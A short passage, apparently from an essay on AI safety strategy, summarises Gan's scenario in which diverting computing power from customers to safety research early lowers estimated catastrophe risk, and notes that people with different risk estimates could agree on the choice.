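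In Gan's main scenario, taking computing power from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The dividing line between the two sources of computing power is the same in both cases, so two employees who put the risk at 75% and 25% could still agree on which source to use. The size of the benefit depends on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, and the three views in the table differ on this.
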